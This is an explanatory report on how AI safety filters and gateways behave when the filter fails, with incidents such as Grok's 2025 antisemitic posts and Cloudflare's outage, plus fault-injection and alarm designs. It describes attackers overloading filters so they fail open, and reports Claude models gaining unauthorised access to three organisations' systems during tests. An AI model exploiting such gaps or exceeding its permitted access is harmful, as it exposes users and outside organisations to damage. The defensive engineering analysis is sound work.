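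Artificial Analysis timed the filters one request at a time, after discarding 20 warm-up requests. For all but one filter, it measured the time on the machine that ran the filter. This is a fair way to compare filters, but it leaves out the network delays and queues that cause gateways to time out in practice. A company that set its time limit from such measurements would have no margin for heavy traffic.

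Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, found that attackers can also deliberately slow filters built on language models by overloading them. They also found that capping the filter's work lets unchecked actions through if the filter fails open, or shuts out legitimate users if it fails closed.

### Breaking a filter on purpose

None of these experiments stops a running filter while the service continues and then counts the harmful answers. Anthropic's comparison comes closest, but Anthropic removed the filter before the test began, so the results don't show what the gateway does when a running filter stops.

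A direct test would use fault injection, which means deliberately breaking a component to see how the rest of the system behaves. The retailer could run it on a copy of its assistant that no real customers use. Testing with ordinary requests would be slow. If one request in 10,000 produced a harmful output, someone would have to review about 100,000 unscreened answers to find ten harmful ones. With 1,000 attack prompts as effective as Anthropic's, the assistant would produce about 860 harmful answers without a filter and about 44 with one.

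The retailer would have to repeat the test for each type of fault, because a gateway that blocks messages when the filter crashes may let them through when the filter is slow or returns an unreadable verdict. It would also have to keep sending prompts while the filter restarts, in case the model begins answering before the filter is ready. To turn the result into a yearly figure, it would need to know how common such attacks are among its customers.

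## Incidents in which a safeguard stopped working

Safeguards sometimes stop working in live services. These incidents resemble the retailer's situation more closely than laboratory tests do, but they are harder to interpret because nobody chose the prompts or arranged a comparison, and companies rarely publish how much got through. Some of the most detailed accounts come from social media platforms and network security, which also rely on automated filters.

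### Grok in July 2025

On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler. X users can tag Grok to ask it a question, and it replies publicly. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes an exchange in which a user asked which historical figure could best deal with a supposed problem. Grok named Hitler and, when asked why, recommended rounding people up and putting them in camps.

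xAI blamed a software update. According to its statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company changed code upstream of Grok at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The change accidentally brought back outdated instructions on how to interpret users' posts. The statement doesn't mention any change to the model itself. xAI noticed the posts the next morning, but the update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m., before the company disabled the chatbot.

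xAI experimented with the instructions to find the cause and identified three passages. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The other two told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI concluded that these lines made Grok put engaging the user above its "core values" and repeat hate speech already in a thread.

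If that is right, the update weakened Grok's built-in refusals. Such refusals are the only protection that an outage can't remove, because they are part of the model's weights. But a model also follows the instructions that its operator's software sends with each request, so a faulty update to those instructions can weaken the refusals without changing the weights.

No filter seems to have stopped working. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) quotes a message from Grok's account saying that xAI had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X" since learning of the content. This suggests that Grok either had no output filter for hate speech before then or had one that missed these posts. A good output filter could have stopped many of them despite the faulty instructions.

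The evidence for xAI's explanation comes from xAI. A competing explanation is the deliberate change that the company made to Grok's published instructions over the holiday weekend before the incident. The new version told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Experts Czopek consulted thought Grok's instructions and training material had probably both contributed.

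Musk said that Grok had been too compliant with users. The historian Angus Johnston called such explanations "easily falsified" and rejected the idea that users had simply manipulated the chatbot, according to a TechCrunch article on the website of the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Engadget reports that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting.

The deliberate change and the accidental one may both have contributed. Posts made between the two changes would help separate their effects. If Grok was already praising Hitler before 11 p.m. on 7 July, the later update can't be the whole explanation.

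The July incident was the third that year that xAI or one of its engineers had blamed on a change to Grok's instructions. In February, an employee had told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and taxes. xAI blamed an unauthorised change and promised measures to stop employees from altering the instructions without review. The July fault came through an update to the surrounding code, and it is unclear whether that review would have covered it.

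### Harmful output without a known filter outage

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. The models were deliberately run without cyber safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The test environment's isolation failed because a misconfiguration had left the environment open to the internet.

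Neither Grok's posts nor these tests involved a filter outage at a model provider followed by harmful output, which is what the retailer most needs to know about. In January 2025, a user on Microsoft's forum reported that an output filter had failed. That case is closer because it involved a filter failure, but the answer that got through was harmless.

It would also be hard to tell from outside that a filter was down. ITnews' *ChatGPT надавав точні інструкції зі створення біологічної зброї та отрут*, a Ukrainian news report, claims that ChatGPT gave users step-by-step instructions for making biological weapons and poisons after OpenAI updated its models in summer 2025. If the claim is true, the update may have weakened the model's refusals, a filter may have been working but missed the answers, or it may have been down. Users would see the same text in each case, and only OpenAI's records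 could show which protection had failed.

### Facebook's ranking bug

Besides deleting posts, social media platforms can demote them, which means showing them to fewer people. Facebook demotes posts that come close to breaking its rules and posts that its software has flagged as possible violations but nobody has reviewed yet.

The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022) uses an internal Facebook report to describe a failure of this system. The bug had been in Facebook's software since 2019 without any noticeable effect. In October 2021, engineers saw a surge of misinformation in the News Feed, the main stream of posts that users see, but couldn't find the cause. The surge faded after a few weeks and then kept returning until they fixed the bug on 11 March 2022.

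While the bug was active, the software distributed posts more widely if they came from accounts that had repeatedly spread misinformation, and those accounts' views rose by as much as 30%. It also failed to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media. Only demotion had failed, and Facebook could still delete posts that clearly broke its rules.

The internal report also estimated that the bug had exposed up to half of all News Feed views to potential "integrity risks". This means that the faulty ranking may have affected that share of views, not that half of what people saw was harmful.

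The 30% rise is small compared with the increase caused by the retailer's outage, which made harmful output 20 times as likely. One reason may be that demotion reduces a post's audience without blocking the post. If the bug had switched demotion off completely for these accounts, a 30% rise would imply that demotion normally prevents about 23% of views of their posts. (Losing a filter that catches 23% of harmful output would also raise harmful output by about 30%.) But the bug was intermittent and may have affected only some views, so demotion may normally prevent more than 23%.

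Facebook's parent company, Meta, confirmed the bug but disputed its importance. Its spokesman, Joe Osborne, said Meta had detected problems with demotion on five occasions, which coincided with small, temporary increases in its internal metrics. According to TechHQ (2022), he also said the report "vastly overstated what this bug was" because the bug had no meaningful long-term effect on problematic content.

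Both accounts could be accurate. The retailer's outage similarly raised the yearly total by only 2% but sharply increased the risk for people using the assistant at the time. The Verge doesn't report the number of posts or additional views, so outsiders can't calculate how much harmful content the bug added. The cause is better established, since Meta traced the problem to a software bug and fixed it.

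### Violent videos on Instagram Reels

In February 2025, Instagram users around the world found their Reels feeds, which show short recommended videos, full of footage of people being beaten or killed. Meta, which owns Instagram, apologised and said it had fixed an error in what the app recommended to some users. CBS News' *Meta apologizes for error that exposed some Instagram users to violent content* reports that the company gave no details of the cause.

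How long the error lasted is also unclear. CBS dates the complaints to Wednesday 26 February, but Duffy writes in *Meta apologizes, fixes glitch that caused violent video recommendations on Reels* that users reported the videos on Tuesday. According to Straight Arrow News' *Meta apologizes after Instagram users subjected to graphic content*, a Wall Street Journal reporter still saw disturbing videos late on Wednesday night, after Meta said it had fixed the problem. The error may therefore have lasted less than a day or nearly two days.

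Many of the videos carried Instagram's "sensitive content" label, and some of the people who saw them had turned on a setting meant to limit such material. Instagram had therefore recognised these videos as violent, and the failure probably came later, when the label should have kept them out of people's recommendations. A gateway could fail in the same way if it received a verdict of "harmful", recorded it, and delivered the answer anyway. The retailer wouldn't find this fault by counting filter errors, because the filter would have classified the answer correctly.

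A later investigation by CBS News (2025) makes it harder to say how much the error added. Users told CBS that Instagram had shown them unwanted violent videos both before and after 26 February. CBS also identified more than 300 accounts that Instagram suggested to users despite having flagged some of the accounts' posts as sensitive. Users would probably have seen some of that day's content even without the error.

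The investigation does include one rough measure. Matthew Furman, a student who runs more than 40 pages of graphic videos, noticed months-old posts going viral on 26 February and estimated that his pages gained about 200,000 followers that day. Meta's fix would not have removed those followers, so his pages could keep showing them violent videos after the error ended. The retailer's formula leaves out such lasting effects. Similarly, a user who gets a harmful answer from a chat assistant during an outage can keep it and pass it on.

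### YouTube and Facebook without their reviewers

In March 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic forced platforms to send home many of their content reviewers. At YouTube, software normally flags videos that may break the rules, and reviewers then check them, clearing millions every quarter. The software kept running during the pandemic, but YouTube had far fewer people to correct its false alarms.

YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes the choice the company faced when it had fewer reviewers. It could limit removals to what the remaining reviewers could check, which would leave more harmful videos online, or let software remove more videos without review, which would take down more harmless ones. YouTube chose the second option and accepted even lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled.

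| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos restored after an appeal | About 41,000 | About 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Restored videos as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

The removal figures come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause* (2020), and the numbers of appeals and restored videos from The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI*. (YouTube's own post says that removals more than doubled, but these figures give a rise of 87%.)

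YouTube wrongly removed at least 161,000 videos in the second quarter, about 120,000 more than it restored in the first. The true number is probably higher, because fewer than 3% of removals led to an appeal. It is almost certainly lower than the estimate of more than five million we would get by assuming that all removals were wrong as often as the appealed ones, since people are more likely to appeal when they think they have done nothing wrong.

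YouTube's policy was less drastic than a gateway that fails closed, because it removed what the software flagged, while such a gateway blocks everything when it has no verdict. YouTube also reduced the harm from its mistakes by assigning more staff to appeals and usually not issuing strikes (formal warnings against an account) for removals that no person had reviewed. Although some of the policy's drawbacks are known, its benefit remains unmeasured because YouTube's post doesn't include an estimate of how much harmful material the policy kept from viewers.

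Facebook had the same shortage of reviewers, but the effect on some kinds of content was the opposite. The company relied heavily on people to review posts about suicide and self-injury, Rosen (2020) explains in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*. Facebook acted on 1.7 million of these posts in the first quarter and 911,000 in the second, according to Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020). For hate speech, where Facebook had expanded its automated detection, the number rose from 9.6 million to 22.5 million.

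On Instagram, the numbers recovered after the company brought reviewers back. Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (2020) shows that Instagram took action on 277,400 posts containing suicide and self-injury content in the second quarter and 1.3 million in the third. For child nudity and sexual exploitation, the count rose from 481,000 to 1.0 million. This recovery, together with the earlier fall, is stronger evidence that the loss of reviewers reduced enforcement than the fall alone.

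But the number of posts a platform acts on also changes for other reasons. Facebook had acted on five million suicide and self-injury posts in the last quarter of 2019, so the count had already dropped by two thirds in the first quarter of 2020. The reviewers didn't leave until March, so their absence would explain a drop of only about a third, even if Facebook had taken no action at all that month.

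The shortage also limited Facebook's ability to measure the problem. Facebook prioritized removing harmful content, so it couldn't calculate how much violent and adult content users saw in the second quarter. It also couldn't always offer appeals, which would have revealed some of its wrongful removals. When a common-cause failure disables both a filter and the staff or software that would measure the harm, a company may never learn how much harmful content got through.

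### One faulty file at Cloudflare

Cloudflare relays and protects traffic for many websites. One of its products scores each request by how likely it is to come from a bot (an automated program), and website owners can use the scores to decide which requests to block. The scoring model needs a file listing the traits it should use, and Cloudflare sends a new version to its whole network every few minutes.

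On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions made the program that writes this file list many traits twice. Cloudflare (2025) explains that the file then exceeded the limit of 200 traits that the software could handle. At the time, Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old version of its proxy, the software that handles each request, to a new one. The same file had a different effect on each:

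- On the new proxy, the bot-detection module crashed, and visitors got an error page instead of the website.
- On the old proxy, requests went through without an error, but every one of them received a bot score of zero.

Website owners' bot-blocking rules treated a score of zero as a sign of a bot, so sites using those rules on the old proxy also blocked large numbers of real visitors. Sites that didn't use the scores were unaffected.

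Both proxies therefore shut out legitimate visitors, but the old one did so only because zero happened to be at the blocked end of its scale. Suppose the retailer's safety filter scores each answer from 0 for harmless to 1 for harmful, and the gateway blocks anything above 0.8. If a similar fault gave every answer a zero, the gateway would let everything through, even if the retailer had set it to fail closed.

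Cloudflare's email filter lost access to a source of data on the reputation of senders' addresses, which made it less accurate at detecting spam. It continued to deliver mail, and Cloudflare observed no critical effect on customers. The same incident caused a crash and a wrong score in other parts of the company's network.

An automated test detected the problem at 11:31 UTC, three minutes after customers' traffic first produced errors. Diagnosis took much longer. For a while Cloudflare's systems produced a mixture of good and bad files, so the network kept recovering and failing again, and staff suspected an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, also went down by coincidence. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all services had recovered by 17:06.

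The evidence linking the fault to its effects is stronger here than in any of the other incidents. Cloudflare published the database query behind the faulty file and the error message that followed. ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet services from outside, also found that the errors occurred when the bot-detection feature tried to evaluate requests. But the harm was lost access. Cloudflare doesn't report that more bots got through, so the incident provides little evidence of how much bot traffic would have got through if the feature had failed open.

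### From platforms to chat assistants

Platforms filter content that already exists, so a short fault can expose many people at once to material they didn't ask for, as when Instagram's recommendations failed and the app showed users violent videos. A chat assistant produces harmful text when a request leads it to, usually because someone wants that text, so a filter outage mainly affects what people get when they ask for something harmful.

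A chat assistant's model may also refuse a harmful request that the input filter misses, whereas people see a violent video that a platform's filter misses. Facebook's 30% is therefore a poor estimate for the retailer. It could be too high if the model refuses nearly everything harmful, or far too low if the retailer's filter has high recall and customers are trying to get past the model's refusals.

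The difference between a platform and a chat assistant matters less for software and staffing failures. Either can fail to act on a correct label, contain a bug for two years before it has any effect, or lose the staff who would have measured the damage.

Platforms can also correct more of their mistakes afterwards. YouTube restored videos and xAI began removing Grok's posts, but the retailer can't take back an answer a customer has already read in a private chat.

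### Failures that nobody reports

Most of these incidents are public because many people saw the effects or because somebody inside the company disclosed them.

| Incident | How soon the company noticed | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|
| Grok, 2025 | Within hours | The posts were public |
| Anthropic's evaluations, 2026 | After about three months, for the earliest | Anthropic disclosed them |
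| Facebook's ranking bug, 2021–22 | Saw the first surge in October 2021, but took about five months to fix it | An internal report reached The Verge |
| Instagram Reels, 2025 | Unknown | Users saw the videos |
| YouTube's lack of reviewers, 2020 | At once | YouTube published its removal figures |
| Cloudflare, 2025 | Within minutes | Websites showed error pages |

Anthropic began searching its old transcripts only after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. Without that disclosure, the three breaches might have stayed unknown for longer. Sahar Massachi, a former member of Facebook's integrity team, asked "How would we even know?" about accidental faults on large platforms.

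A filter outage in a private chat assistant would be even harder to discover. Grok's answers appeared on a public social network, where anyone could take a screenshot. If the retailer's assistant gave a harmful answer during an outage, only the customer who asked would see it.

The public cases are a biased sample. They overrepresent failures with dramatic effects, so a typical lapse may cause less harm than they suggest. They also omit an unknown number of lapses that nobody noticed or reported, so the short list is not evidence that filters rarely fail.

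## How resilience engineering treats protections that can fail

Engineers who design chemical plants, aircraft and secure computers assume that a protection may be broken when someone needs it. Resilience engineering, which studies how systems cope when parts fail or conditions change, builds on their methods. The retailer can use these methods to decide what its gateway should do when the safety filter returns no verdict, and to detect quickly that verdicts have stopped.

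### Refusing by default

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for secure computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One, fail-safe defaults, is that a system should deny access unless it finds a reason to allow it. They credit the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. Computer security courses still teach it, and Levchenko's 2017 university lecture *Principles* uses the page from the original paper.

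Their reason is that a mechanism that grants permission tends to fail by refusing people who should get in, and they soon complain, whereas a mechanism that excludes people tends to fail by letting the wrong ones in, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

A safety filter works by exclusion, looking for harmful text and stopping it. The retailer can still write its gateway to work by permission, delivering an answer only when the filter returns the word "safe". A missing or garbled verdict then blocks the answer, whereas a gateway that blocks only on the word "unsafe" would let it through. This wouldn't help if the filter wrongly called everything safe, and it doesn't improve the filter's recall.

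Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted systems to check every access, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. The retailer's model therefore shouldn't answer anyone after a restart until the filter is ready. They were wary of reusing the results of earlier checks, too. During a short outage, a gateway could reuse old verdicts for common customer questions, but it would have to discard them whenever the screening rules changed.

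### Separate protections and regular tests

IEC 61508, the standard behind the checklist for common-cause failures, covers equipment that prevents accidents, such as a valve that shuts when the pressure in a tank gets too high. It distinguishes safe failures, in which the valve shuts for no reason, from dangerous ones, in which it stays open when it should shut. A filter that fails open is a dangerous failure in this sense. The standard also calls for protective equipment to be kept separate from the ordinary controls, or for those controls to meet the same safety requirements.

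If an AI filter and its model run on separate servers, the filter can fail while the model keeps answering. The retailer can then prevent unscreened answers only if its gateway fails closed, meaning it blocks answers whenever the filter is down.

A valve may sit unused for years, so engineers test it on a schedule to find out whether it has seized. IEC 61508 treats protections needed no more than once a year differently from those needed more often. If a valve is rarely needed, regular testing will probably reveal a fault before an emergency occurs.

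The retailer's filter has to deal with 1,000 harmful outputs a year, or almost three a day. If it failed silently and completely, about 40 additional harmful answers would reach users, on average, before a monthly test found the fault. With an automatic test every five minutes, only about one such failure in 200 would let even one additional harmful answer through.

### Whether another layer helps

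In functional safety, the field that IEC 61508 belongs to, engineers get credit for each additional protection if they can show that it fails independently of the others. The sociologist Charles Perrow was much more doubtful. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems are bound to have accidents because their parts interact in ways nobody foresees and because trouble spreads faster than people can step in, a property he called tight coupling. An added safety device is one more part that can interact with the rest. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate added for safety came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

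A chat service is tightly coupled, because an answer follows a request within seconds and a gateway may wait only two seconds for a filter's result. A second filter adds another quota, credential and time limit. If a service receives 10 million requests a year and each filter is down for 0.1% of them, at different times, a gateway that blocks requests whenever either filter is down would block about 20,000 a year, compared with 10,000 with one filter.

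Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats safety as a problem of control. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that accidents can happen even when every component works as its designers intended, if nothing keeps the whole system within safe limits. Her method looks for four ways in which a control can go wrong, and each has a counterpart in a filter:

- The control doesn't act (no verdict arrives).
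- It acts wrongly (the filter passes harmful text).
- It acts too early or too late (the verdict arrives after the user has read the answer).
- It stops too soon or goes on too long (screening ends before a streamed answer does).

A second copy of the same filter helps if the first stops running, but hardly helps if the filter follows a wrong rule, because both copies follow the same rule. Leveson is sceptical of redundancy for this reason.

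Erik Hollnagel, one of the founders of resilience engineering, puts more weight on people. In *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014), he describes safety as the ability to succeed under varying conditions, which depends on people adjusting what they do. An organisation has to be able to respond, monitor, learn and anticipate. On this view, the retailer might gain more from a night shift that knows how to switch filter providers than from a third filter. Hollnagel doesn't reject barriers, and he has written a book about designing them.

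Perrow warns that a layer can do more harm than good but gives no way to calculate when. Some layers help. In Yang's tests, fixed rules caught most of what a language-model judge missed. A second filter is probably worth its complexity if it misses different things from the first and the retailer has decided what happens when only one responds.

### For and against failing closed

A customer who gets an error message can usually try again later, but the retailer can't take back a harmful answer. Failing closed also makes a fault obvious, because customers complain. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, classes failing open as a design flaw. It attributes the flaw to a desire to keep products working and reduce support costs, and warns that failing open gives administrators a false sense of security.

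One of MITRE's examples is the network switch, which normally sends data only to the intended machine. When the switch's address table overflows, it may send all data to every machine, which lets an eavesdropper read it. An attacker can cause the overflow on purpose, and could use the same method against the retailer's filter by flooding it with requests.

But failing closed is safe only if refusing access does no harm. Massacci, in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security*, argues that Saltzer and Schroeder assumed that people use computers to get information. Someone who is refused information is no worse off, but this isn't true of systems that control physical objects. Massacci describes an attack that cut off heating controllers in the Finnish city of Lappeenranta from the internet. The controllers kept restarting to try to restore the connection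 until the heating shut down. Residents were freezing for a week before someone reconnected the system by hand behind a firewall.

A refusal leaves most of the retailer's customers no worse off. But someone who has mixed two cleaning products, feels ill and asks the assistant what to do may get worse without an answer. A refusal can also interrupt an agent partway through a task, after it has taken a payment but before it has placed the order.

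When a safety filter fails, a shop's emergency exit is a better example to follow than a locked door. R. E. Smith uses the example in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*. Nobody can come in through the exit from the street, but people inside can leave in an emergency. The retailer could similarly block the model's answers during an outage and still show a fixed page with emergency numbers and a way to reach a person. If an agent is partway through an order, the retailer could let that order be completed or cancel it, but block new ones.

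An attacker who overloads the filter, as Zhou and colleagues describe, can stop a service that fails closed or get unscreened answers from one that fails open. The retailer's choice therefore depends partly on whether it expects attackers to want to disrupt the service or get harmful answers. It can make both attacks harder by limiting the number and length of each customer's messages.

Staff may respond to repeated shutdowns by switching the gateway to fail open during a busy sale, then forget to switch it back. A fail-closed filter that is often down may therefore give less protection than its setting suggests.

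### A rule for comparing the costs

When the filter returns no verdict on a request, the retailer can compare the expected loss from answering it with the expected loss from blocking it. H is the loss from a harmful answer, and B is the loss from blocking a legitimate request. As before, q is the share of requests that would yield harmful output without a filter.

If the gateway delivers the answer, it causes harm with probability q, so the expected cost is q × H. If it blocks the request, it turns away a legitimate customer with probability 1−q, so the expected cost is (1−q) × B. Failing open is cheaper only if:

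q × H < (1−q) × B

Dividing both sides by q × B gives the break-even point:

H / B < (1−q) / q

With the retailer's q of one in 10,000, the right-hand side is 9,999, so the retailer should fail open only if a harmful answer does less than 9,999 times as much damage as a blocked question. In the earlier example, where harmful demand rose fiftyfold during the outage, q was one in 200 and the break-even ratio falls to 199, so failing open can be wrong during an attack even if it makes sense on an ordinary day.

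If a coding assistant has the same q and a blocked request costs a programmer 50 cents' worth of time, failing open is cheaper when the average harmful answer does less than about $5,000 of damage. The damage may be below that limit for an assistant that only writes text, since much of the harmful information it could provide is easy to find elsewhere. If the assistant can also run code and connect to other computers, both q and H may be higher. At a q of one in 1,000, the limit drops to about $500.

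Blocked requests hurt the programmer's employer, while malware mostly harms strangers. A company that considers only the harm to itself will therefore fail open too often.

A filter against help with biological weapons is at the other extreme. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Suppose that only one request in 10 million would yield real help with such a weapon, and that a blocked request costs $1. Failing closed then breaks even if a harmful answer costs about $10 million on average. If a catastrophe costs $100 billion, failing open is cheaper only if fewer than one in 10,000 harmful answers leads to a catastrophe. Nobody has data on that probability, and a company would need a good argument that it is so low to justify failing open.

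Failing closed for biology alone is easier to justify. If one request in 1,000 concerns biology, a simple rule can pick those requests out, and all the dangerous requests are among them, then q within that group is one in 10,000. The break-even cost falls to about $10,000, so blocking the group is worthwhile if even one in 10 million harmful answers leads to a catastrophe. Everyone else can keep using the service. This depends on the rule recognising disguised biology questions.

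The rule uses averages, which are a poor guide when one very rare outcome accounts for most of the harm. It also treats B as fixed, though a customer may barely care about a five-minute outage but leave after a two-day one.

### A small backup filter

If the main filter fails, the retailer can check text with a backup instead of delivering everything or nothing. The backup can be a small classifier or a set of rules installed on the gateway's own machine, where it needs no network connection or outside quota. The gateway calls the main filter first. If no usable verdict comes within the time limit, the gateway runs the backup on the same text and delivers the text only if the backup passes it.

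A backup filter with 70% recall prevents 70% of the harmful answers that an outage would otherwise let through. The retailer's 10,000 unscreened requests would then produce 0.3 harmful answers on average instead of one, or 15 instead of 50 if harmful requests had surged. If the backup also wrongly blocks 5% of legitimate requests, it would block about 500, while a gateway that fails closed would block all 9,999.

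The cost rule shows when this is worthwhile:

| Cost of a harmful answer, as a multiple of a blocked request | Cheapest choice during the outage |
|---|---|
| Below about 700 | Fail open |
| About 700 to 32,000 | Backup filter |
| Above about 32,000 | Fail closed |

The backup may also fail when it is needed. It does almost nothing between outages, so its rules can become outdated without anyone noticing. A traffic spike that overwhelms the main filter may also overload the gateway's machine. Running the backup on 1% of normal traffic and comparing its decisions with the main filter's would reveal most of these problems.

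### Other ways to keep part of the service

The gateway can instead limit what the model can do. When the filter stops returning verdicts, the gateway sends requests to a less capable model, or keeps the same model but removes tools such as web access, payments and code execution. It lifts either restriction once the filter has worked normally for a few minutes. The customer can still ask about a parcel, and removing the tools limits any harmful output to text.

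But a weaker model isn't always safer. Some of the small models that Shahani and Scheutz tested complied with most harmful instructions, so the retailer should choose a substitute that reliably refuses such instructions as well as having limited knowledge. The switch may also bypass a filter that the retailer attached only to the main model. Removing tools mid-task can leave an order half-finished, as described above.

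Separate capacity is meant to prevent the outage. The retailer measures its busiest hour, reserves enough filter servers and quota for that load, and keeps other projects from using them. MITRE recommends a similar division of resources so that a failure in one part doesn't spread. The reserve costs money even when idle, so it is an obvious place to cut spending, and it becomes too small if traffic grows or the retailer adds long documents to its prompts. It also doesn't protect against a faulty update.

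A circuit breaker is software that stops calling a component that keeps failing. It counts errors, and once they pass a limit, such as half of all calls in a minute, it makes no calls for the next minute. It then sends one test call and resumes normal traffic if that succeeds. This gives an overloaded filter time to recover and prevents the retry storms that Pandey and Singh simulated.

If the gateway fails open, though, a circuit breaker can make the leak worse. A filter that fails on half of its calls still screens the other half, but once the breaker trips, nothing gets screened. The retailer should therefore combine it with a backup filter or a gateway that fails closed. (The vocabulary is a trap here, because engineers call a tripped breaker "open", as in an electrical circuit, even when the gateway behind it blocks everything.)

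The last option is to hold answers back. The model writes its answer, the gateway stores it and tells the customer that a check is pending, and the gateway delivers the answer once the filter is working again and has passed it. No unscreened text reaches customers, and nobody has to ask again. But the retailer receives about 1,140 requests an hour, so a half-hour outage leaves about 570 answers waiting. If the filter can handle 20% more than normal traffic, it needs two and a half hours to clear them. Many customers will have left by then. Programmers may also set the queue to release answers when it fills up. It would then fail open when the most unscreened answers are waiting.

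### Testing a filter by breaking it

Netflix made fault injection widely known by shutting down its own live servers at random. On its test copy, the retailer can send a steady stream of messages for ten minutes with the filter working, ten with one fault in place and ten after removing the fault. The faults should include these:

- The filter's program stops.
- Every verdict arrives a second after the time limit.
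- Half the calls fail and half succeed.
- The verdict is a word where the gateway expects a number.
- The filter rejects calls because the quota is used up or the credential has expired.
- Every message gets a score of zero.
- Everything restarts, with the model ready before the filter.
- The gateway switches to the backup model.

Besides harmless questions and attack prompts, the test can use a marker phrase, a harmless string that the filter is set to block. Antivirus makers have long used a harmless test file in the same way. If the phrase gets through, the filter has failed, and testers can tell without reading the answers. Testing the output filter requires a separate phrase that the input filter allows and the prompt asks the model to repeat.

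For each fault, the testers count:

- answers delivered without a valid verdict
- marker phrases and harmful answers delivered
- harmless requests blocked
- unscreened answers that are missing from the log
- minutes until an alarm goes off.

If the gateway is supposed to fail closed, the pass mark for faults that stop the verdict is zero unscreened answers in all three periods. A short test can't establish this firmly, because after n attempts without a failure, the rule of three only puts the true failure rate below 3/n, with 95% confidence. The retailer would need 3,000 clean attempts for each fault to conclude that fewer than one request in 1,000 gets an unscreened answer. When a fault makes every score zero, the gateway will deliver the marker phrase whatever its setting, so the pass mark for that fault should be based on how long the alarm takes.

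A gateway that fails open can't reduce additional harm to zero, so the retailer has to decide how much to accept. If it accepts five additional harmful answers a year, about 0.5% of requests can go unscreened, which is equivalent to about 44 hours of outage. With one outage a month, staff would have to detect and end each within about three and a half hours. The log should also contain every unscreened answer so that the retailer can tell whether it stayed within its limit.

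These tests cover only faults somebody thought of. They also need to be repeated after each update to the gateway or filter, because a new version can change a default setting.

### Alarms for missing verdicts and silent monitors

In the live service, the simplest alarm compares the number of answers delivered with the number of valid verdicts from the safety filter. The two counts should come from different sources, because a gateway that supplies both may miss answers that took another route. The model provider's usage records offer an independent count of answers, since the provider charges for each one.

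The retailer needs both a short-term and a daily limit on unscreened answers. An alarm at 10 unscreened answers in five minutes would catch a complete outage almost at once, since about 95 requests normally arrive in that time. It would miss a fault that affects 3% of calls, which leaves only about three answers unscreened every five minutes but more than 800 a day. A daily limit of 50 would catch that fault within a couple of hours.

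When a monitor is silent, it may have nothing to report or it may have stopped running. Engineers often have monitors send a regular signal, called a heartbeat, to a separate system that raises an alarm when the signal stops. The heartbeat shows only that the monitor is running, and a monitor may keep sending it after it has stopped receiving the copy of the traffic it is supposed to check.

At the retailer's scale, waiting for an unusually long gap between blocks is too slow a way to detect a failed filter. The filter blocks only about 2.6 harmful outputs a day, so by chance alone it would block nothing on about 27 days a year. Staff would have to wait around three days without a block before they had strong evidence of a fault. It is faster to send the marker phrase through the service every few minutes and check that both the filter and the monitor react.

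A rule that responds only to the marker phrase could keep catching test messages while the classifier behind it is down. Staff should therefore include ordinary attack prompts among the test messages and change those prompts regularly. The alarm also has to reach people by a route that doesn't depend on the network it monitors.

### What security standards and the law ask

OWASP, a non-profit organisation, publishes a widely used list of the ten most serious risks for web applications. *OWASP Top 10 2025 Released* (Underhill, 2025) reports that the list's November 2025 draft added a category for software that handles errors badly. The advice is to design systems that fail closed. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025* lists 24 weaknesses in the category. Several could disable a filter, such as failing to act on a detected error, ignoring a returned value or having no instructions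 for an unexpected one. The OWASP list is guidance for developers and has no legal force of its own.

Control SC-24 in the US standards agency NIST's catalogue of security controls for government systems, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Fail In Known State*, requires a system to fail to a known state. It lets the organisation specify the details, including the state itself and the failures covered. In *Fail to Known State*, NIST defines the idea as failing to "a pre-determined state" and explains that a safe one helps prevent injury and destruction. The retailer could arguably meet the wording of SC-24 by documenting that its gateway fails open, though this would be hard to reconcile with the control's purpose if the filter guarded against serious harm. Massacci similarly complains that a US Department of Homeland Security catalogue instructs organisations to choose between failing open and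 failing closed without explaining how to decide.

Rules for particular products can be stricter. ATO Pathways, a site that lists security requirements, includes a rule that FortiGate firewalls must fail to a secure state if their filtering stops unexpectedly. This is a close precedent for AI services because a firewall screens network traffic much as a safety filter screens text.

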